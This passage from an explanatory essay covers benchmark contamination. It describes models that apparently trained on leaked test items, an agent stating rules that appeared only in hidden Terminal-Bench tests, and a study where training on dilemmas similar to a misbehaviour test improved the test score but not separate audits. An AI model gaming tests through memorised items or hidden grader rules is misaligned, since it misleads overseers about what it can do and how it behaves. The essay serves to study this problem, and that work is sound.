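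| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |

Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the programming problems. Compared with a drop in accuracy, this kind of copying is much better evidence that a model trained on the test questions, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long question word for word by chance. But a model may also have trained on questions that it doesn't recite in this test.

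*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculates the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 tests falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moves it from first place to last. DeepSeek's falls only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

The corrected score is deliberately harsh because it gives no credit for leaked problems, which a model might have solved anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only 19.9% of the problems were not identified as leaked, and ERNIE solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. Either ERNIE can solve most such problems without having seen them, or many of the 19.9% had leaked undetected. Testing it on new problems like those in GSM1k would help settle this.

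The paper also repeats a comparison on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had changed. The success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. As with the altered mathematics problems, some of the drop could be because the changed tasks are harder.

Another result points more specifically to memorization. While working on 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that operate a computer, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on 1 task. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model could guess some of the rules without having seen them. In one task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test allowed for a four-part chorale, but music textbooks also give conventional ranges.

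### What new and private questions leave open

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that items from a public test can get into training data through other datasets that reuse them, even when developers exclude the original. To prevent this, *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps its questions private and publishes only the scores and a few illustrative examples, though this makes the results harder to reproduce. Another approach is to replace the questions regularly. ArxivRoll, from *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), automatically generates private items in which a model must put text in order, fill gaps or predict what follows, and uses them to estimate how far public tests overstate ability.

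Test sets are hard to keep private, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues thought that companies usually don't train on such data, but kept a few finished problems in reserve in case GSM1k leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so later models may have been trained on it.

Even a question that has been kept secret may be of the same kind as those in the training data. GSM1k was designed to match GSM8K closely, so it can reveal memorised answers but not whether a model can handle a different kind of problem. A model trained on a million similar word problems could do equally well on both sets and fail on a problem set out as a table. Similarly, a sketch drawn tomorrow will be new to every existing model, but the training data may already include many other sketches. To test for a shift,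 the tester also has to change some feature of the questions that probably stayed constant in the training data.

New questions can also be harder than the old ones or have worse answer keys, as happened with ImageNetV2 and the irrelevant clauses added to mathematics problems. The checks on GSM1k address this better than most, but Zhang and colleagues warn that GSM1k is highly similar to GSM8k rather than identical.

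### Training on cases like the test

The same problem arises when the test measures conduct instead of accuracy. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) describes attempts to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. One test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could act badly. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour.

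Training on quite different material worked better. In one experiment, the model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which the model itself faced the dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

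These models' scores on the same test are not equally informative. The test was close to an iid evaluation for the model trained on similar cases, so a good score showed mainly that it had learned how to behave in dilemmas of that type. The same score from the model trained to give advice was evidence that its training had generalized to a new kind of situation, because the test was a shifted evaluation for that model. The scores alone could not distinguish these two cases, but the separate audits could, because they differed from both models' training data.
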